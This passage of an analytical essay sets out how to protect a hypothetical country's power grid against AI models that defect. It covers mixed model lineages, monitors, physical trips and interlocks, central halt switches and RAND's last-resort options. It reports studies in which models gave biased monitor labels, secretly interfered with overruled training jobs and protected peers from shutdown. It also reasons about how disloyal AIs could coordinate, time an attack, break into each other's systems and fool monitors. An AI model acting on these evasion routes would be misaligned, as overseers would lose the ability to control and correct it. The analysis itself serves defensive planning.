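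For the grid, one lineage could dispatch power, a second could monitor it, and a third could plan restoration after a blackout. If the monitor is a copy of the dispatch model, the chance of a blackout stays at 6.0%. If the monitor comes from another lineage and stops half of all attacks when it is loyal, the chance falls to 3.6%. A loyal restoration model can shorten a blackout but doesn't prevent it. A long blackout then requires both the dispatch and restoration lineages to defect, which has a 1.2% chance.

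That 1.2% assumes that the restoration model can't operate the grid until people connect it. If it has live control all year, either lineage can cause a blackout and the risk is 10.7%. Staff would therefore have to test the restoration model on a simulator. They would also need a restart plan that it didn't write, in case it is the disloyal one.

Of these roles, monitoring has the best experimental support for using a different lineage. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models grade records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The graders had to label whether the model had followed the instruction. It plainly had not, but the researchers told the graders in the prompt that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the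 wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers.

The Claude models had mostly understood the records. When the prompt said that developers would penalise the opposite label, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. Many people would sympathise with a model that protects a refusal to spy on citizens, but a grid company can't rely on a monitor that changes its reports based on their consequences.

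The comparison between developers is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Models from other lineages may protect different behaviour. A stricter definition of compliance also cut the Claude models' errors to between 7% and 23%, so clear instructions provided some of the same benefit as changing lineage.

Adding more monitors of the same lineage soon stops helping. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that monitors built on the same foundation model share a blind spot, which limits detection however many there are. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand monitors are no better than five independent ones. The paper also finds that AI detection helps mainly with reversible damage, and that preventing irreversible damage requires acting beforehand.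 A company could likewise monitor ordinary switching and require a vote on commands that might destroy a transformer.

DeBardeleben suggests rotating roles between models where the cost is reasonable, so that fixed pairs don't develop predictable blind spots. Nardo suggests assigning models at random, which keeps a scheming model from predicting which model will check its work. Both ideas suit monitors, but rotating the dispatch role would eventually give every lineage live control, so a model planning to defect could wait for its turn.

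### When a lineage can't be sure of the others

The formulas treat defection as a random event, but a disloyal lineage could choose to hold back because it doubts the others will join. Suppose an attack needs all four lineages. With q = 5% and c = 1%, each lineage has a 5.95% chance of being disloyal, and the shared cause accounts for 1 percentage point of that. If a lineage knows it is disloyal, the chance that the other three are too is only about 17%. That is far below the 90% it would need to justify attacking if failure were nine times as bad as success is good. Copies of one model that always decide alike could be almost certain that the others would join.

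The deterrent depends heavily on c. If q were 1% and c were 5%, each lineage would still be disloyal 5.95% of the time, but a disloyal one could then estimate an 84% chance that the others would join. It could be even more confident if it recognised the shared cause, such as a planted trigger phrase. A shared cause therefore makes joint disloyalty more likely and also makes each disloyal lineage more confident that the others will join.

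Getting a disloyal lineage to wait is only a partial success. People have time to discover it, but it keeps its role, and each new generation of models brings another chance of a shared cause. If that chance were an independent 1% per generation, the chance of at least one shared cause over ten generations would be 9.6%.

Some human rulers have tried something similar by "counterbalancing" the army with presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside its command. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data from many countries and 16 case studies, and found that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the coup, and less because the forces find it harder to coordinate.

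Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that it does not deter coup attempts, sometimes provokes them by causing resentment, and makes them more likely to become civil wars. AI models may not feel resentment as soldiers do, but a loyal and a disloyal lineage could fight over the same breakers, one closing them and the other opening them. Control room staff might not immediately know which lineage was loyal, so they would need a way to disconnect both.

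If the comparison holds, a government should expect more protection from a loyal lineage's resistance than from a disloyal lineage's doubts. The loyal lineage then needs a way to resist, such as control of its own regions, a veto or a direct line to the control room. It could also supply an attack scenario that a disloyal dispatch model has left off its list.

### Bargains, signals and break-ins

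Disloyal lineages might resolve their doubts by bargaining, but the first to propose a plot risks exposure. With the illustrative numbers, if the proposer is disloyal, there is about a 21% chance that a particular other lineage is too, so the proposal has about a 79% chance of reaching a loyal model. If loyal models always report such proposals, the plotter fails 79% of the time. If they report only one in ten, it fails 8% of the time.

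Recent evidence gives little reason to assume the higher rate. None of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face alerted a person, and all eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected another model against instructions. The presence of another AI system can also change how a model treats its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, adding a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

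That experiment also gives some support to mixing lineages. It tested how four models, each from a different developer, responded to decisions about shutdown. Some strategically overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied. A mixture may therefore contain a model that complies, but these models were fairly old, so a buyer would have to test current ones.

Operators can make bargaining riskier for disloyal models by sending each lineage fake proposals and checking whether it reports them. A disloyal model that suspects a test might report the proposal to look good. The tests still help, because the model then has to treat a real proposal as a possible test too. A company that did this would have to give its models an easy way to reach a person.

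A common signal, such as the outbreak of war, would let disloyal lineages time their defection without communicating, although different models are worse than copies at settling on the same choice. A disloyal lineage still would not know from the signal whether the others were disloyal, and a loyal lineage that saw the same war would keep working. The signal is therefore most dangerous when c is high and each disloyal lineage already has good reason to expect others to be disloyal too.

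Breaking into the other lineages' systems is a more serious threat, because it makes their loyalty irrelevant. Suppose four lineages must all take part in an attack, but a disloyal minority has a probability h of taking over the equipment that the loyal ones control. The risk then moves from the "all must join" figure towards the "any one is enough" figure:

P(attack) ≈ 1.0% + h × 18.4%

With h = 10%, the risk is 2.8%. If h is above about 27%, four lineages are more dangerous than one. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a well-secured simulated network in all 12 runs. This suggests that h could be far above 27% if the lineages' networks are connected and nobody is defending them. A company that can't separate the networks might be safer with a single lineage.

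The tools that connect models to equipment also have to be separate. DeBardeleben notes that a shared tool interface can compromise components that were supposed to be separate. Prue adds that most advanced AI runs on NVIDIA chips, so a flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable models from several vendors at once. Prue recommends buying some hardware from other manufacturers.

### What diversity costs

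Some lineages will be less capable than others, so using several puts weaker models in some roles. A reader of *The Case for Mixed Deployment* points out that if one developer's model is much more capable than the rest, a copy of it could be a better monitor than an outsider. This is a good argument about honest mistakes. But if the dispatch model defects, a copy that makes the same decision will catch nothing, so an outsider that catches even a third of attacks is better. The company could put the strongest model in charge of dispatch and have a weaker one look only for dangerous commands, which may be an easier task.

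Using several lineages also gives outsiders more to attack. Each model needs credentials, network connections and staff who understand it, which is also the case against running a second operating system. A company could save money by connecting all its models through one interface, but that interface could then cause them all to fail together. Separate interfaces give an intruder more places to try, though breaking into one does less damage. The Gradient Institute warns that diversity may also make a system less consistent and efficient.

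A country may not be able to find four lineages. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, large datasets and rare expertise, which prue expects to keep the number of developers small. Governments could support more developers by buying from them, but *Could a company overpower nations* describes a conflict between keeping several companies equally capable and preventing AI takeover. A closer race leaves each company less time for safety work. In the formulas, supporting more developers would increase k and might also increase q.

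Because training separate models from scratch is expensive, Nardo recommends varying the later training of one base model, for example by giving the versions different instructions, written principles or training goals. These versions would all belong to one lineage, so they would help only if disloyalty comes from the later training that differs between them. Nardo also recommends using models from different developers, which is the safer choice when a country can afford it.

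### Measuring q and c

Estimating q requires knowing how likely each lineage is to be disloyal, and behavioural tests give some idea of how lineages differ. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked 12 models to run a fictional training job after making clear that the model had objected and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid any interference.

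The lineages clearly differed in how often they hid their interference, but the experiment shows why q is hard to measure. Versions from the same developer also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in only two, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. The researchers also searched for scenarios that provoked certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a statement that it might be in a test.

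The number of runs also matters. A model that secretly interferes 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without interfering. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 runs without interference. Even these would measure behaviour only in that scenario, and a patient disloyal model might pass them all. To estimate q better, researchers would need a way to examine a model's aims directly, or tests that the model can't distinguish from real work.

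All 12 models interfered in at least some runs, which is relevant to c. Models from six developers overrode their managers over the same moral objection, though they mostly did so openly. This shows that a single situation can provoke disobedience across many lineages, but it is far from a joint attack.

Nardo lists several indirect ways to estimate how closely two models' loyalties are linked:

- Ask experts how much they would revise their opinion of one model if the other turned out to be scheming.
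- Compare the models' behaviour on many tasks, especially ones designed to bring out deception.
- Measure how much training data they share.
- Compare their internal representations.
- Work out their kinship, which is the fraction of training steps they had in common before they diverged.

Outsiders could carry out only the first two without the developers' help. For the others, a government would need access to weights and training records, which it could require in its contracts.

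Software security, where one AI model may write a program, another defend it and a third look for flaws, offers a way to measure how well one model checks another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines a coincident-failure ratio for any pair of models, which is the second model's miss rate on the first model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent. If the second model is a monitor that misses 5% of the planted flaws but 20% of the first model's own, the ratio is 4, and the monitor is much less useful than it looks.

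Ghanem recommends remeasuring the ratio after every model update and not assuming that models are independent because their vendors differ. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, mixing models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. The ratio measures mistakes, so a grid company would have to adapt it to cover deliberate sabotage. The company could train a copy of the dispatch model to sabotage a simulated grid, then compare how often the monitor misses that sabotage with how often it misses sabotage that people designed.

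Researchers could also study shared causes by creating a harmless one. Ghanem suggests planting "canaries", distinctive pieces of text, in public sources. If a canary later turned up in models from five developers, a malicious document could probably have reached all five too. This test would identify one route for a shared cause, but not how likely an attacker is to use it, and it would miss causes nobody has thought of. A low measured value of c is therefore best treated as a minimum.

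Another experiment would test the layouts themselves. A reader of *The Case for Mixed Deployment* proposes giving a defending team two powerful models, each of which might be loyal or secretly trained to insert backdoors. The team would try to get useful programs written without letting any backdoors through, and could switch models if one seemed suspicious. A grid company could run the same experiment on a simulator, with the models in the roles it plans to give them.

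The easiest number to measure is probably h, the chance that a disloyal lineage can take over the others' equipment. Testers could put each model in an isolated replica of the company's network, give it the credentials it would have in deployment, and tell it to seize the switches assigned to the other lineages. A model might fail on purpose to hide its abilities, so testers should also run the test with the strongest attacking model they can get from another developer. If any of these models succeeds in more than about a quarter of its attempts, the company should separate the networks before it adds another lineage.

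## Protections that do not depend on AI behaving well

A shared cause might make all of a country's AI lineages defect at once, however many it uses. A grid company can prepare for that only with protections that don't depend on how its AI models behave. These include springs, wires, locked cabinets and people. The company can't protect everything this way, so it has to decide which outcomes matter most.

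### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for making this choice, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). The laboratory starts by assuming that a skilled attacker who targets a network will get in, whereas most computer security tries to keep intruders out. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has all the necessary tools. They were thinking of human saboteurs, but their description also fits a dispatch unit quite well, except for physical access.

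The method has four phases:

1. Engineers and security specialists list the outcomes that would cripple the company, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair. They score each one on criteria such as how long it would last and whether the company could trust the same system afterwards.
2. They map the systems behind the worst outcomes and look for "unverified trust", where one system relies on another that nobody has checked.
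3. They plan the attack themselves, listing the information, access and equipment it would take.
4. They change the equipment or the procedures so that the attack can no longer produce the outcome.

One scoring criterion is how widely the company uses the equipment under attack. For example, a utility might install the same remote terminal unit, a device that passes commands to substation equipment, at every site. Freeman and colleagues warn that if an attacker disabled all the units, the utility might not have enough staff to replace them.

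The fourth phase separates protections, which make an outcome impossible to cause by digital means, from mitigations, which help the company notice an attack, respond or recover. For example, if a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be a disaster, engineers can put a float switch in the tank. The switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, whatever commands the computer sends.

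The float switch works equally well against a hacker and a defecting AI system, but many other mitigations would be weaker against the AI system. For example, the third phase identifies documents and equipment that an attacker must obtain, so that staff can watch for attempts to get them. A dispatch unit already has most of what it needs, so staff would see few such attempts.

### A turbine that stops itself

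A power station's steam turbine shows how the method works. Steam turns the turbine, and the load on the generator holds it back. If the breakers between the generator and the grid open at full power, the load disappears and the turbine speeds up. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, warns that a turbine can disintegrate at high speed and throw out fragments.

The energy in the spinning parts rises with the square of their speed. If H is again the number of seconds that this energy could replace the generator's full output, then a turbine that keeps receiving full steam reaches m times its normal speed after

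H × (m² − 1) seconds

With an inertia constant (H) of four seconds, it reaches 112% of normal speed in about one second and 120% in 1.8 seconds, so nobody in the control room could react in time.

To destroy the turbine, a defecting unit has to open the breakers, stop the speed governor from closing the steam valves, and defeat the overspeed trip, a separate device that shuts off the steam. The unit opens breakers as part of its job and might find a way into the governor, but engineers can block the attack at the trip.

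Most small turbines have a mechanical trip with a spring-activated bolt, according to Bloch, in *Consider overspeed protection retrofits*. The bolt sits slightly off-centre in the spinning shaft, and a spring holds it in. The force pushing it outwards is

mass × distance from the centre of the shaft × (speed of rotation)²

The outward force on a 200-gram bolt whose centre of mass is one centimetre off-centre is about 197 newtons at the normal speed of 3,000 revolutions a minute and 248 newtons at 3,360, which is 112% of normal. A spring that holds with 248 newtons keeps the bolt in during normal running and lets it out at that higher speed. The bolt then hits a lever that releases the steam valves so that they close. The trip contains no software, so a dispatch unit can't reprogram it.

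Mechanical trips have drawbacks of their own. Staff usually test one by running the turbine up to the trip speed, and Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* points out that the turbine is not guaranteed to trip. Emerson sells an electronic replacement that staff can test while the turbine runs normally. EPRI's guide called systems with weights and springs obsolete, although most power plants still used them when it came out.

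These are good reasons to modernise. But Emerson advertises full integration with the plant's control system, which could give an attacker a way to reach the trip. Attackers have already targeted programmable safety controllers, in the Triton attack. A company could use an electronic trip for ordinary faults and keep a bolt, set slightly higher, as a backup.

Either kind of trip also needs valves that close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* relies on redundant valves, with regular inspection and testing, to make a dangerous overspeed very unlikely. Redundancy gives more protection here than among dispatch units because valves can't coordinate with each other, although they may share a fault.

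Even a perfect trip protects only the turbine, so if a dispatch unit disconnects 20 stations at once, the region still loses power. Crews can then restart those stations, whereas replacing 20 wrecked turbines could take years.

### Wires, one-way links and speed limits

A hardwired interlock prevents an action unless some physical condition holds. For example, engineers can wire a breaker so that it won't close unless the grids on either side are synchronised. The interlock protects against the dangers its designers foresaw, but it can't block a series of commands that are each permitted and only dangerous in combination.

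A one-way data link, or data diode, has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. A power station can send its readings out through the link, but nobody can send a command back through it. This suits AI systems that forecast demand or look for signs of wear, but not a dispatch unit, which has to send commands. The link also doesn't protect against bad advice that staff follow, or against a second connection installed for remote maintenance.

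Where an AI system does need to control equipment, engineers can limit how far or how fast it changes a setting. Suppose a region has 10 GW of generators and 1 GW in reserve, and a separate device lets the dispatch unit change total output by at most 50 megawatts (MW) a minute. A defecting unit would need 20 minutes to use up the reserve, which gives operators time to notice and take over. If demand rises by 3 GW over two hours in the evening, a unit working as intended has to add only 25 MW a minute, so the limit doesn't interfere.

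The limit has to apply to the region as a whole. If each of 40 stations had its own limit of 50 MW a minute, the unit could change the region's output by 2 GW in one minute. The limit also has to cover breakers, or the unit could disconnect the stations. If a large station fails, the limit means that even a loyal unit can replace the lost output only slowly, so automatic equipment outside the unit's control has to fill the gap.

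A safety limit stored in software may fail if an attacker can change it. Freeman and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack, devised by the researcher Reid Wightman, on the drives that control electric motors. These drives store a "skip frequency", a speed they should avoid because it causes damaging vibration. Wightman found that an attacker could often overwrite this setting and make the motor run at the dangerous speed.

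Recovery tools kept offline, such as laptops, backup programs and printed restart plans, don't prevent the initial damage, and they go out of date. Somebody has to update them without connecting them to any system the AI controls.

Companies can also use physical controls to reserve some powers for people. With a switch in the control room, operators could cut the wires that carry the dispatch unit's commands and hand each station over to its own staff. The unit couldn't prevent them from using the switch, but it could try to persuade them that they had no reason to.

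### Halting the models

A model disconnected from the equipment keeps running, and developers are working on ways to stop the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. For research, the company has built a central system that tracks every job using a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

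According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job has to send a request to OpenAI's servers each time it needs more output from the model, and the servers reject these requests once Control Room has marked the job as stopped. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all the requests it covers until it works again.

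This default is a strong point because a model can't keep running by disabling the off switch. Deciding when to use the switch is harder. AI monitors look for misbehaviour, and some alerts go to staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a job if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. However, a monitor that shares the model's aims might never raise an alert.

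Even 35 seconds is too slow to prevent a sudden blackout. In the earlier example of an island that lost 2 GW of imports, the frequency fell to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. A central halt would be more useful afterwards, to stop the units from interfering with repairs.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that the company has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to customers. Both depend on OpenAI running the model, because OpenAI can refuse only the requests its servers receive. If a grid company runs a model on its own computers, requests to the model don't go through OpenAI, so neither arrangement can stop it.

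Models with downloadable weights are the clearest case, because thousands of companies may hold copies and the developer may not know who they are. A government could order everyone to stop using the model, but to enforce the order it would have to find and check each copy. The same problem would arise if a model had secretly copied its own weights to another server.

Halting a model also stops the services that depend on it. If one model dispatches every region, halting it has the same immediate effect as every dispatch unit refusing to work at once. Suppose that halting the model costs the country C, that a defection would cost D, and that halting would prevent all of that harm. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability of defection is greater than

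C ÷ D

If a defection would do 20 times as much harm as halting the model, officials should halt it once they think defection is more than 5% likely. If trained staff can dispatch by hand and reduce the harm from a halt to a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Manual fallbacks therefore help after an attack and also let officials justify using an off switch when defection is less likely.

### RAND's last resorts

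A government might also face AI systems that have already spread beyond anyone's control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme responses to an AI that is spreading around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and on a global scale.

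One protection is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics on the ground. Each pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. The metal walls of a building without windows cut a pulse's strength to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar shielding. The pulses might therefore do more harm to the power grid than to the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.

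Shutting down the Internet would be difficult because engineers designed it to survive damage. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the main networks could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine are American. But other computers keep copies of the records for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
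- Crews could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, including planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

An Internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the Internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also cut off many of the services they were trying to save.

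The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue's copies and delete them. Vermeer thought such tools relatively more likely to work than the other options, partly because a hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue had to steal its computing power. But the tools are speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control, and one that shared a lineage with the rogue AI might join it.

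Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. The study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Those measures are more relevant to the hypothetical country, at least at first, because the company knows where the computers running the dispatch units are. If the units copy themselves elsewhere before anyone acts, the country's situation becomes much more like the one Vermeer studied.

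### Cost, convenience and deception

Every physical protection costs money and makes a system less flexible. Freeman and colleagues recommend a cost-benefit analysis before any change, since a new device can bring new risks, such as an interlock tripping when nothing is wrong. If a company has 200 interlocks and each trips falsely once in 20 years, it will have ten unnecessary shutdowns a year, and managers will want to remove some of the interlocks.

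People also bypass protections that slow them down, as staff at Petro Rabigh did when they left safety controllers in program mode. Suppose technicians bypass an interlock 2% of the time for maintenance. An accident has a 1 in 50 chance of happening during a bypass, but an AI system that schedules the maintenance can wait for one. A company should therefore count a bypass as a period without protection and have people approve it on paper.

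Researchers disagree about how well such measures would hold against an AI far more intelligent than people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even this AI would be subject to the limits of physics and computation. For example, it couldn't use a network to read a secret key stored on an unconnected device. They don't expect perfect security, but they think layers of such safeguards could delay an attack and make it easier to detect.

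*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet reached computers that had no network connection, and somebody can talk a guard into opening a shielded room. The post also argues that governments are unlikely to protect every weapon, water supply and self-driving car in time. These are strong objections to relying on such safeguards everywhere, but they have less force against a bolt in a turbine, which moves without anyone deciding that it should, though somebody could still persuade a technician to disable it.

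Both sides see promise in requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass a control. Like models that vote, these people need separate sources of information, or one false reading could mislead them all.

### Where physical limits fit

These protections work best where engineers can state the danger as a physical quantity, such as a speed, a pressure or a temperature. They work less well where harm depends on the purpose of an action, and they can't make a model do its job. The table applies this to functions in the hypothetical country.

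| Function | Measures that fit | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines, transformers and chemical plants | Mechanical trips and hardwired interlocks | Output stops when the protection acts |
| Power dispatch | Speed limits, independent relays and a manual disconnect switch | Refusal to work, and harm within the limits |
| Payments between banks | Hourly caps on transfers and offline copies of accounts | Refusal to work, and many small false payments |
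| Freight | Minimum stocks and paper delivery plans | Slow misdirection of goods |
| Weapons | Physical keys held by two people | False information given to those people |
| Military planning and advice | Few, apart from minimum stocks of fuel and ammunition | Most of the function |

Planning and advice are the hardest functions to protect, because no instrument measures whether a plan is good. An AI system that plans the army's fuel deliveries could send each convoy to a plausible depot and still leave three brigades short of fuel a month later. The army could limit the damage by requiring every depot to hold ten days of fuel and having soldiers check the level with a dipstick. A general could not use a similar rule to check whether an AI system's assessment of an enemy's intentions was honest, so the army would need officers who can make that assessment themselves.
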